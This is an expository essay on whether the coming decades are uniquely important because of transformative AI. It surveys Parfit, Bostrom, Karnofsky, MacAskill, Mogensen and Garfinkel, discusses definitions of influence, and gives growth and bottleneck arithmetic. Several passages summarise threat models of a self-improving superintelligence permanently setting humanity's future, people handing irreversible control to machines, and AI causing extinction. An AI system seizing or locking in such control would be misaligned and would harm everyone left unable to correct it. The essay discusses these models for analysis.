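# How much the value of the coming decades depends on AI's transformative impact

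## The claim about the coming decades and where it came from

Some philosophers and philanthropic funders believe that the next few decades matter far more than most periods of history. Nearly all recent versions of this belief are based on artificial intelligence (AI), so they depend on how much AI changes the world. If AI changes it as much as farming or industry did, or more, what people do in these decades may shape everything that comes after. If AI matters about as much as electricity or the internet, and spreads at the pace of human institutions, most of the argument for the special importance of these decades needs another basis, perhaps the danger of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

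The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit made a version of the claim in 1984 on grounds quite different from AI. AI became its main support only over the following decades.

### Basic terms

The argument uses expected value, the average of an act's possible results weighted by their probabilities. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) illustrates it with a choice between spending money now and passing it on to somebody later. Suppose the best use of the money today produces 1 unit of good, while the later person has an even chance of finding a use worth 2 units or one worth only 0.5. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so it is better than spending now. If the chance of the better use is only 10 percent, the expected value of waiting falls to 0.65, and spending now is better. Because expected value depends on the size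 of a result as well as its probability, an unlikely event can determine a decision if its effects would be large enough.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important things about what people do now. On this view, the deaths of the living in a war that ended civilisation would be terrible, but the loss of all later generations would be worse. Civilisation might last for billions of years, and on that scale a delay of two centuries matters very little. MacAskill points out that money invested at 5 percent a year grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries. So a longtermist has a reason to save and let others act later, unless the present offers opportunities that later times will lack. This is why funders care whether the claim about the coming decades is true.

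Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, is not AGI, however well it plays. A system that could learn contract law, bridge design and organic chemistry from textbooks, and practise all three as well as a professional, would be much closer.

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted a term for the AI a funder should care about, whether or not it resembled a human mind. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do most of the full-time jobs that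 existed in 2016, at roughly the cost of human workers, could qualify. AGI probably would too, but AI doesn't have to be general to qualify. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could be transformative even if it could do little else, provided it sped up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

People often take "transformative AI" to mean something much weaker than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far smaller change. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The charts show a much larger change after the original Industrial Revolution than for the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world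 wars.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a better one (Good 1962). He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow, and in 1965 he named the process an intelligence explosion.

Whether such a process would take off depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) explains this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* using the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two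 minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI, the counterpart of *k* is the return on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. If the return is below 1, each round of improvement yields less than the last and progress dies out. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. If it is well above 1 and there is no long wait between rounds, a single system might pull far ahead of everyone else. The length of the wait matters as much as the return, and it can be short for an AI that rewrites its own software, because that AI doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only as an illustration, and it isn't evidence about which of these cases is true of AI.

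### From nuclear war to superintelligence

The earliest modern arguments for the special importance of the present grew out of the nuclear arms race. The journalist Jonathan Schell called human extinction "a death in the cradle", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and might have millions or billions of years ahead. Philosophers soon took up the idea, as The New York Review of Books recounts, and Parfit was the most influential of them.

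In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the biggest difference was between the two wars, because only the second also takes away humanity's whole future, whereas most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He therefore held that the end of mankind would be "much worse than most people think" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*). The same book contains the first clear statement of the claim about timing, that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history."

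Parfit returned to the idea in 2011, in *On What Matters*, with the sentence that gave it its usual name: "We live during the hinge of history." He reasoned that rapid scientific discovery would soon give people even greater powers to change their surroundings, themselves and their successors. If humanity used those powers wisely for a few centuries, its descendants could spread through the galaxy and the worst danger would be over. Neither statement mentions AI, and both refer to centuries, whereas later writers refer to decades.

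They also come with almost no supporting argument. MacAskill notes that Parfit's written work never argues for or against the claim, and finds just one argument, in a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015. Parfit said there that human beings may well be the only intelligent life in the observable universe. If so, only they could give rise to a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and they could also destroy that prospect. The danger would fall once people had settled on other planets, since no single disaster could then reach everybody. By this time Parfit thought that nuclear war probably could not end human history, and his simplest example of something that could was a large asteroid. This is an odd example to support a claim about timing, because asteroids were just as dangerous a thousand years ago, and only the ability to do something about them is new.

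The astronomer Carl Sagan, whom MacAskill believes to have influenced Parfit, had a better explanation of why the danger should be greatest now. In 1994 he imagined the same sequence on many worlds. Intelligent life evolves, discovers the laws of nature, and quickly gains the power to save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations learn restraint and survive what Sagan called the time of perils, while others perish. The phrase now refers to a limited period of unusually high extinction risk followed by lasting safety, a view that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) develops at length. On this account, the period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered viruses could make it more dangerous. AI can be counted among the perils, but the argument does not depend on it.

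Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom base the claim entirely on AI. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compared humanity with the first molecule that could copy itself. That molecule was probably a poor replicator, but it mattered enormously because all later life descended from it. Humans may likewise be the first minds able to build a civilisation, though far from the best possible. The first AIs to improve themselves could have a similar place in later history, and their values would then shape civilisations far larger than one planet.

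Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the idea its fullest treatment. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. Bostrom argued that humans would come to depend on a superintelligence for their survival, just as many animal species now depend more on human choices than on their own. Humans do have one advantage, because they make the first move. Bostrom called the task quite possibly "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced" (quoted in Oxford Martin School, 2014), and probably the last.

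In MacAskill's reconstruction of the reasoning behind this, an AI gains the power to improve its own intelligence, and each gain makes the next one easier. Within perhaps days or weeks, it is more capable than all of humanity combined. Its goals then permanently determine what happens to humanity and to every resource within reach, as far as distant stars. Those goals reflect human values only if its makers have managed to instil them.

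Besides the technology, this differs from the time of perils in the kinds of disaster it covers and in its timing. Extinction is no longer the only disaster, since a civilisation could survive for billions of years with bad values fixed in place. Sagan's dangerous period began with the atomic bomb and ends whenever wisdom catches up, while Bostrom's decisive moment comes when somebody builds superintelligence, so a forecast about AI is also a forecast of when that moment will come. Without superintelligence, this version gives no reason to single out the coming decades. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not put the point in terms of a special period. *Hinge of history*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists Parfit, Ord and Karnofsky as open supporters of the claim and treats it as only implicit in Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

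### Karnofsky's chain of argument

Karnofsky came to the subject as a grantmaker. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, and wrote that without this belief AI would have had a lower priority at Open Philanthropy. The foundation began to fund work on AI risks partly for that reason. Five years later, in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he said it was unhealthy for the foundation to make very large decisions based on a hypothesis that nobody had written down in one place, because sceptics had nothing to criticise. He meant to fix that with *The "most important century" blog post series*, which he published in 2021 on the blog Cold Takes. He claims almost no originality for the series, and credits Bostrom, Yudkowsky and technical reports by the foundation's own staff among its sources. His contribution was to put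 the steps of the argument in order, as follows.

1. *A stable civilisation that spans the galaxy is possible.* Karnofsky's main illustration is "digital people", conscious minds that run as software. Such people could make copies of themselves, live at different speeds and settle places where bodies cannot go. Whoever designed their surroundings might be able to keep particular values or rulers in place for billions of years. This step says nothing about AI. It also claims only a possibility: Karnofsky gives more than even odds that something, such as extinction or some barrier to space travel, will prevent the expansion.

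2. *That future could arrive much sooner than people expect.* For most of history more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. Growth therefore sped up. A couple of centuries ago the loop broke, because extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. Anything that turned resources into new inventive minds would close it again, and 100,000 years of progress might then take ten. Digital people could do this, so strictly the step does not require AI either, though Karnofsky considers AI the likeliest route.

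3. *AI able to do this will probably arrive this century.* Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, describes a system, or a collection of systems, that automates everything people do to advance science and technology, and calls it PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It need not be AGI. It need not set off an intelligence explosion either, because machines merely as good as people at making more such machines would be enough to restart the loop. In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Here AI is indispensable.

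4. *So people alive this century could shape the civilisation that follows.* They might influence what values it has and who runs it, provided they understand their situation well enough to find actions that help. The conclusion does not name AI, but the words "this century" in it come entirely from the forecast about PASTA.

Much of the series is meant to remove the suspicion that its conclusion is too strange to be true, mainly through a calculation about growth. According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century*, the world economy grew by less than 0.1 percent a year for nearly all of human history, and has grown by more than 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. If it kept growing at 2 percent for another 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy as large as today's. So the present rate cannot last, and people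 alive today live in an exceptional period whatever happens next. That is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the conclusion merely because it makes the present unusual, but it does not show that the present is decisive. The calculation is also consistent with growth simply slowing down.

In the collected edition, Cold Takes' *"Most Important Century" Series*, Karnofsky also gave rough odds for the conclusion. If something like PASTA arrives by 2100, Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century ever for humanity at 50 percent or more, and the chance that it is the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy at 25 percent or more. Multiplying these by the two-thirds forecast for transformative AI, a term Karnofsky uses almost interchangeably with PASTA, gives about one in three and one in six. Karnofsky did not intend the figures to be precise, and has conceded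 that the series does not adequately explain how complete the automation must be or how values would become fixed. Even so, the odds are high enough that the argument does not rest on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. In the interview Karnofsky doubted whether the same priorities would follow if the probability were only 0.1 percent.

In the series, Karnofsky considers what follows if someone accepts the galactic future but rejects the forecast about AI. Suppose the necessary technology takes 500 years, or even 100,000. The delay would be too small to see on a timeline of the galaxy, and people alive today would still be among the earliest members of an immense civilisation. But an era that lasts 100,000 years can be extraordinary even if the next thirty have no special importance, and Karnofsky grants that this version lacks "the same urgency for our generation in particular".

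## What it means for a period to be important

Calling the coming decades important can mean any of four things. A period is *eventful* if a great deal changes in it. It is *decisive* if it settles how the long run will go, leaving fewer likely futures than before. It is *influential* if a given amount of money or work does an unusual amount of expected good during it. It can also be *good or bad for the people who live through it*, whatever its effect on later generations. A period can have one of these properties without the others, and the size of AI's effect matters differently for each.

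How eventful the period is depends most directly on the size of AI's effect, since the amount of change is what makes AI transformative, but it also depends on speed. According to a feature in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2025), AI may rival steam, electricity and computing, but history suggests that its full economic effect will take time. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, makes a similar point about general purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy. They usually transform economies, armies and politics, but slowly and unevenly, because many obstacles delay their use. If AI's effect were as large as that of industrialization but took 150 years to arrive, no single decade would have to be especially eventful.

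For a period to be decisive, more than one outcome must have been possible, and the one that comes about must last. The amount of visible change is a poor guide to whether a period meets these conditions. Suppose early humans had dwindled to a few bands, and one more year of drought would have finished them off. The year the rain came would be among the most decisive in history, even though little would have visibly changed. A technology could also transform everything without making the period decisive, if it would have done so in much the same way whatever anybody chose. AI with a very large effect could plausibly fix outcomes for a very long time, which writers on the subject call lock-in, but the size of its effect doesn't guarantee that it will.

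A period is influential only if people can affect how it turns out. MacAskill notes of the time of perils that if extinction risk were high now but nobody could reduce it, that fact would be of historical interest but wouldn't help anyone decide what to do. In the simplest case, influence is the expected good that a unit of resources can do, *p* × *V*, where *p* is how much it raises the probability of a good outcome and *V* is how much more that outcome is worth than a bad one. A larger effect from AI raises *V*, but it may leave *p* unchanged or even lower it, if the forces driving the technology become too strong for any donor or official to redirect. A period can also be influential before anything decisive happens. If lock-in is coming in 2070, people in 2040 might still shape the values of those who will be alive for it.

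Whether a period is good for the people in it depends on their health, income, freedom and safety. A larger effect from AI could be better or worse for them, since the same rise in output might enrich nearly everyone or mainly the owners of the machines. A decade in which AI helped cure most cancers would be wonderful for those alive, even if it made no difference to life in the year 3000. A longtermist would give that decade little special weight, but many other people would consider it the most important of their lives.

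### MacAskill's definition of influence

MacAskill wanted a definition that would help a donor decide whether to give now or later. The influence of a time (he calls it "influentialness") is the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, as opposed to investing it. The idea comes from a model by Philip Trammell of when philanthropists should spend. In the model, the good a donor does depends on the amount spent, on how quickly additional money loses its effect, and on a scale factor for the opportunities of the time. With the form that economists usually give to diminishing returns, the good done at time *t* is

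*s*(*t*) × *x*^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where *x* is the amount spent, η measures how quickly returns diminish, and the scale factor *s*(*t*) is the influence of the time. If η is 0.5, for example, four times the money does twice the good. A fund that grows 17,000-fold over two centuries would then do about 130 times as much good if both times were equally influential. So spending the whole sum today beats saving the whole sum only if today is more than 130 times as influential as the time two centuries ahead. If returns did not diminish at all, today would have to be 17,000 times as influential.

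Influence in this sense depends on what people can do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines somebody in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and had a chance to discourage him from entering politics. That person was highly influential even if they let the chance pass.

People's influence also depends on what they know at the time. Suppose a hunter-gatherer could have shaped the entire future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into a large amount of expected good. People today might also have excellent opportunities that they don't understand well enough to use. Later generations might have more influence even with worse opportunities, because they know more about science and morality. For a donor, a large AI effect raises the stakes of acting now, but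 it may also be a reason to wait, since it could leave donors in 2060 much better informed.

The probabilities in the definition are those of the person deciding today, even when the question is what somebody will be able to do in a century with evidence that nobody has yet. MacAskill accounts for this by treating later people as a source of information. Suppose a donor thinks she has a 60 percent chance of using a unit of resources correctly, which would produce 1 unit of good, while a wrong use produces nothing. She expects a later person to have an 80 percent chance. Passing the resources on raises the expected good from 0.6 to 0.8, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units of good to do it. MacAskill admits that it is somewhat cold-hearted to think of future people as "machines for converting resources into good outcomes", but their ability to do this is the relevant fact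 about them for this decision.

The definition covers only direct spending because otherwise earlier periods would nearly always count as more important than later ones. Anyone in 1800 could, in principle, have invested money until 2000 and had a larger sum to spend on whatever good was possible then. MacAskill's notion of investment also includes time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists (people who want to do good for everyone alike), since they can do good later.

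Finally, influence is a property of a person at a particular time, which MacAskill calls a person-time, because people alive in the same year have very different opportunities. Even if the present offers unusual chances to protect the long-run future, a farmer in a rural part of the Central African Republic has no access to them. Including person-times in the model can help a donor choose whom to fund as well as when. "The coming decades are influential" is shorthand, since it might be true of only a few thousand officials, engineers and funders.

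### Mogensen's objection

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds this definition unclear in ways that affect what one can conclude from it. It is unclear partly about whose beliefs count. MacAskill uses the probabilities of people today, yet he also holds that people in the past had less influence because they knew less. Judged by what people know today, someone in the past may have had an option with enormous expected value, and their ignorance kept them from recognising it without making it less valuable. Mistaken moral beliefs raise the same problem, since they affect what a person chooses without changing the options available.

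Mogensen proposes a fix, which he credits to a referee and to Ben Eggleston. He supposes that the person had tried to do as much good as possible, then uses that person's beliefs to work out what they would have chosen and today's beliefs to work out how much good the choice would have done. This gives the right result for the hunter-gatherer, who would have missed the opportunity, and for the person in 1910, who would have taken it.

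The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment. But he also says that people in 1600 might have been able to change the values of their time, for instance through religious institutions, and he treats this as direct spending. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because one can persuade a country to abandon judicial torture without creating any impartial altruists. Mogensen asks why anyone would draw the line there. It is also unclear whether money spent on recruiting altruists, or work that gives existing altruists more power, counts as spending or investment.

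Longtermists cannot accept the obvious general rule that investments aim at distant benefits and direct spending aims at immediate ones. They think that the best use of resources is to improve the far future, so all their best options would count as investments and none would add to the influence of the present. Longtermism would also recommend investing over giving now by definition.

A time could be "more influential" than another in two senses. Direct spending might do more good then, or the *advantage* of spending over investing might be greater. Suppose direct spending could do 1 unit of good in 1600, 5 in 1900 and 20 today, and investing could do just as much in each year. Influence would have risen twentyfold in the first sense but stayed the same in the second, and a donor would have no reason to prefer either option at any of these dates. Mogensen thinks MacAskill's historical comparisons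 use the first sense, although MacAskill's practical question needs the second.

A narrower version of the concept is still usable if resources count as invested when somebody will be able to redirect them later. Money in an index fund is then clearly an investment, and money spent on dismantling a warhead clearly is not. Recruiting altruists also counts as investment, because the recruits can decide later what to work on. Changing public morals is somewhere in between. So it still makes sense to compare a foundation that spends its endowment this decade with one that lets it grow, provided the comparison takes both options as they stand today. Comparisons across centuries are much less reliable, particularly when the best opportunity of an earlier century was to change what people believed.

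### The Industrial Revolution as a test

The Industrial Revolution was eventful, and people at the time could tell that something large was happening. Mounk points out in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* that the powers of the spinning jenny and the steam engine were evident once the first factories appeared in the north of England.

The Industrial Revolution's effect on the people who lived through it was mixed, and historians still dispute it. According to Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026), handloom weavers gained at first because mechanical spinning made their yarn cheaper, but their wages and working conditions deteriorated after the power loom arrived. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, find that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, although cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. The economist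 David Ricardo had expected machinery to help workers but changed his mind. Atkinson (2025), in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, disputes the common claim that average workers waited more than fifty years for the benefits. Both could be right, since weavers were not average workers. In either case, a period that made later generations rich was bad for many people in a leading trade.

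It is harder to judge whether the period was influential. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a 2018 talk at an effective altruism conference, Ben Garfinkel, who researches the effects of AI, accepted that the far future matters most and that AI may change the world as much as industry did. But he denied that these two premises make work on AI a good way to improve the future. It is hard to think of anything an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go better in a way that would still benefit people today. It is also hard to see how an early user of the wheel or an early maker of steel could have given those technologies a lasting and foreseeably better effect.

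On this view, longtermists care about leverage, which requires an outcome that could go either way, a result that lasts, and someone who can foresee which result is better. Transformative change doesn't supply any of these. Even if an Englishman during industrialization knew that factories would spread, he would not have known from this which factory law or patent would make the twenty-first century better.

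The best historical reply is that some of his contemporaries did change something lasting. In the late 1780s a small group of London activists began campaigning against the slave trade, which most Britons who thought about it had regarded as an unalterable fact. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, explains why MacAskill gives the campaign so much attention in his 2022 book. MacAskill thinks that the end of slavery was not inevitable, and that the activists acted in "a moment of plasticity", when British values could have developed in several directions. He draws on the historian Christopher Brown, who argues that the American Revolution made slavery a political issue in Britain and created conditions that might easily never have arisen. The activists also did not need to forecast the modern economy,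 because they could see that slavery was wrong and had good reason to think that ending it would still be good two centuries later.

Industrialisation itself may have caused much of the turn against slavery, though. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, collected about 12,000 petitions against slavery and the slave trade that British towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. To measure industrialisation, they combined national trends in coal use and industrial output with the locations of coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills, which local politics in 1800 could not have influenced. Parishes sent more petitions as they industrialised. On a surviving 1806 petition from Manchester, manufacturers were the largest group among signatories whose occupations are known, and they tended to sign early. Members of Parliament with industrial interests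 were more likely to vote against slavery, and only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30 percent of members with merchant interests.

Figueroa and Fouka conclude that the Industrial Revolution gave power to people who had liberal values and little to lose from abolition. The activists may still have mattered, since Quakers started the movement, and being a Quaker predicted membership of the anti-slavery society even better than being a manufacturer did. But if industrialisation would have brought abolition a few decades later anyway, the activists spared huge numbers of people from slavery and may have changed little about today's world. The activists' example also doesn't show that anybody could have steered industrialisation. At most, they used a period of upheaval to change something else by changing people's values, which is the kind of work that is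 hardest to classify as spending or investing.

Another reply is that AI is unlike the steam engine. Three versions of this argument came up in the questions after Garfinkel's talk and in the comments on the transcript.

- *People may hand over control.* Humans could transfer more and more decisions to machines until they can no longer take them back. Garfinkel thought this probably the strongest reason to see AI as different, and fairly plausible over a very long time. He did not expect such a point soon, however, and noted that if the handover took a thousand years, people today would have little say in it.
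- *AI could kill everyone.* One commenter saw this as the great difference, since nothing comparable was at stake in the agricultural or industrial revolutions, and safety research and policy could reduce the risk.
- *There are many ways to build AI.* Nobody could have got far with a triangular wheel, so the wheel's inventors had little choice about its design. Several quite different kinds of AI might become powerful, and the cost of switching between them could preserve an early choice.

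The argument from extinction fits Garfinkel's conditions best. Extinction is permanent, and a longtermist can know that it is bad without forecasting the year 2300. The argument must still show that the danger is real and that work done now can reduce it. The argument from design is weaker, because an early choice might persist even though nobody could tell in advance which choice was better. The argument from control depends entirely on speed, and Garfinkel's doubt about speed dates from 2018, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. All three arguments also require AI to be more than an ordinary technology. Garfinkel still put AI safety and governance well above most alternatives, though he thought no cause had a decisive argument in its favour. He ranked them highly partly because he guessed that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on them with the very long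 run in mind.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky's phrase "most important century" combines several of these senses. In an appendix to his Cold Takes series, he gives it two meanings. The weaker one is that this is the most important century *for humanity*, because humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events. Civilisation might end, or digital people or AI systems might come to outnumber and outpace ordinary humans. This century would then be humans' best chance to influence what comes after them. A different century could still be the most important for other beings. For chimpanzees, it may have been one in which humans were emerging, and for whatever succeeds humanity, it may lie far ahead.

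In the stronger sense, this is the most important century *for all intelligent life in the galaxy*. That requires enough lock-in this century to fix the values of civilisations that go on to fill the galaxy for billions of years.

Both meanings describe a decisive century whose outcome people have a chance to shape. Neither is quite MacAskill's question, since a century is long enough that it can make sense to save money for later in it. A fund that earns 5 percent a year grows more than elevenfold in fifty years. If the critical choices come in 2080, this could be the most important century in both of Karnofsky's meanings, and a donor in 2030 could still do better by waiting.

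It is also possible for transformative AI to arrive this century without making it the most important century. Suppose AI causes a revolution as large as the industrial one, and nine more of that size follow in later centuries before civilisation settles into a stable form. With nothing to distinguish the ten, the chance that AI's century is the most important of them is 10 percent, even if transformative AI is certain to arrive. Nobody knows how many such revolutions lie ahead, so the probability that this century is the most important could easily change by a factor of ten while the forecast about AI stayed the same.

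The objection also applies to earlier periods. The world wars or the Cold War may have mattered more than anything people do now, because they determined which countries would build AI. MacAskill's condition about knowledge answers much of this objection. A diplomat in 1914 could not have foreseen how a treaty would affect machine intelligence, so that moment may have been pivotal for AI but was hardly influential in that respect.

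Later revolutions are more of a problem for Karnofsky's claim that this could be the most important century, and he answers mainly by pointing to acceleration. The world has changed faster and faster, and PASTA could continue the trend. He imagines the first bacteria saying they live in the most important five billion years, the first complex animals saying the most important eon, and somebody in the Scientific Revolution saying the most important millennium. A digital person in 2080 might speak of the most important decade, and more advanced successors of the most important day. All of them could be right, because each shorter period lies inside the longer ones. If AI speeds up history enough, several of the later revolutions will also fall within this century, so it can still be the most important one.

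If the greatest changes come in the 2080s, and digital people or AI systems are by then making the decisions, today's humans may have little say in the most important part of the century. Karnofsky chose the phrase "most important century" mainly as a wake-up call, and writes that the series would be "importantly right" even if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

Whether a period is the most important or just unusually important matters more to some people than to others, depending on what they have to give. A foundation that can keep its money for a century has to consider whether a later period will offer better opportunities, even if the present is already extraordinary. A forty-year-old engineer cannot save her working years for 2150. She could use them to recruit successors, which MacAskill would count as investing, but if she wants to work on the problem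 herself, it is enough that the next twenty-five years offer unusually good opportunities.

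## How large AI's effect would have to be

People who argue about AI's importance usually compare it with electricity or the Industrial Revolution. The two changes differ greatly in size, and neither comparison is exact enough to show what AI would have to do for the coming decades to stand out.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an early scale for practically irreversible changes, meaning those that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The scale grades these changes by how many areas of life they affect and how extreme they are. Narrowly transformative AI changes a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI also causes radical changes in the usual measures of human progress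 and well-being, as farming and industry did. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to this radical level, a much larger change than Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mean by the same term.

The scheme's narrow level shows that a technology's importance doesn't depend only on its economic effect. Nuclear weapons had little effect on world economic growth, but they gave a few governments the power to kill a large part of humanity. But the scheme has no level above the Industrial Revolution, and its criteria leave out speed, which matters a great deal to a claim about decades. A four-level scale can include both a higher level and speed.

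- *Ordinary effect.* Economic growth stays close to its old rate. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts. Such inventions may even have been necessary to keep growth at 2 percent, which over 150 years makes people about twenty times richer.
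- *Comparable to the Industrial Revolution.* Growth, or some other broad measure of human welfare, leaves its old path for good. A lasting rise in growth from 2 to 5 percent a year would probably qualify, since incomes would then double every 14 years instead of every 35.
- *A century in a decade.* Technology advances as far in ten years as it would have done in a hundred at the recent pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI is likely to cause this. A century of 2 percent growth multiplies output about sevenfold, so to match it in ten years the economy would have to grow by about 22 percent a year.
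- *Faster still.* The pace itself keeps rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the simplest equations, growth of this kind becomes infinite on a particular date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that in a finite world, frictions usually slow it down long before then. How much this level differs from the one below depends on how late they do so.

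"Comparable to the Industrial Revolution" can also refer to how much growth sped up. Growth would then have to rise about tenfold again, to 20 percent a year or more, which is in the third level. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use the comparison this way in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, where they define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent above its previous peak within a year.

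To illustrate the third level, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours.

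If everything sped up equally, the same history would simply happen faster, but people would still think, argue and learn at their current speed, and parliaments would keep their current schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At the third level, a decade would therefore be eventful, and people would have far less time to correct their mistakes.

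MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a speed-up because AI could make research effort grow much faster. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. When they wrote, AI's total cognitive work was growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. Once the two totals are similar in size, the combined total will grow at close to AI's rate. They expect fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, to speed up most. Drug development and high-energy physics would speed up less, because they depend on slow or expensive experiments.

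### Almost everything and everything

Slow experiments are part of a problem that Karnofsky considers the weakest point of his own argument. His forecast is about PASTA, AI that automates everything people do to advance science and technology. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99 percent of this work. AI might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get permission from regulators. The remaining 1 percent could then hold back everything else.

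This also affects how to read forecasts. Surveys have asked experts when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. An expert who pictures machines doing almost every task may give an early date for something with far smaller consequences. Karnofsky calls these points "about right" and agrees that the consequences he describes would require extreme levels of automation.

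Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2026 that AGI might greatly speed up early medical research, but a new drug helps nobody until it has passed clinical trials, a regulator has approved it and a factory can make it in quantity. Frey adds that much practical knowledge has never been written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint showed how the work was organised. The Ford example is better evidence of a delay than of a permanent barrier, since other countries did learn to mass-produce cars.

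### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

How much the last tasks matter depends on how well extra output from one task can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, extra output from one task adds nothing to total output unless output from the other tasks also rises. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output from a single task would make total output unlimited. Economists who worry about bottlenecks think σ is well below 1.

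Suppose the economy consists of equally weighted tasks. A share *s* of them becomes unlimited, and the output of the rest stays fixed. Total output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The formula comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.* At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the tasks combine as a harmonic mean, as speeds do on a journey. If a journey has a hundred stretches that each take an hour, and ninety-nine of them become instantaneous, the trip takes one hour. It is a hundred times faster, but only improving the last stretch can make it faster still.

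These limits assume that the people whose tasks have been automated stop working. If they instead move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers as before and, with constant returns, produces 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. This multiplies every limit by 1/(1 − *s*), so the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). Erdil and Besiroglu use this version, in which all the economy's inputs can move freely.

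| Share of tasks made unlimited | σ = 0.5, other tasks fixed | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.2, other tasks fixed | σ = 0.2, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 1.8 times | 18 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 3.2 times | 316 times |

At 100 percent the limit disappears in every column, which is why the step from 99 to 100 matters more than any earlier one.

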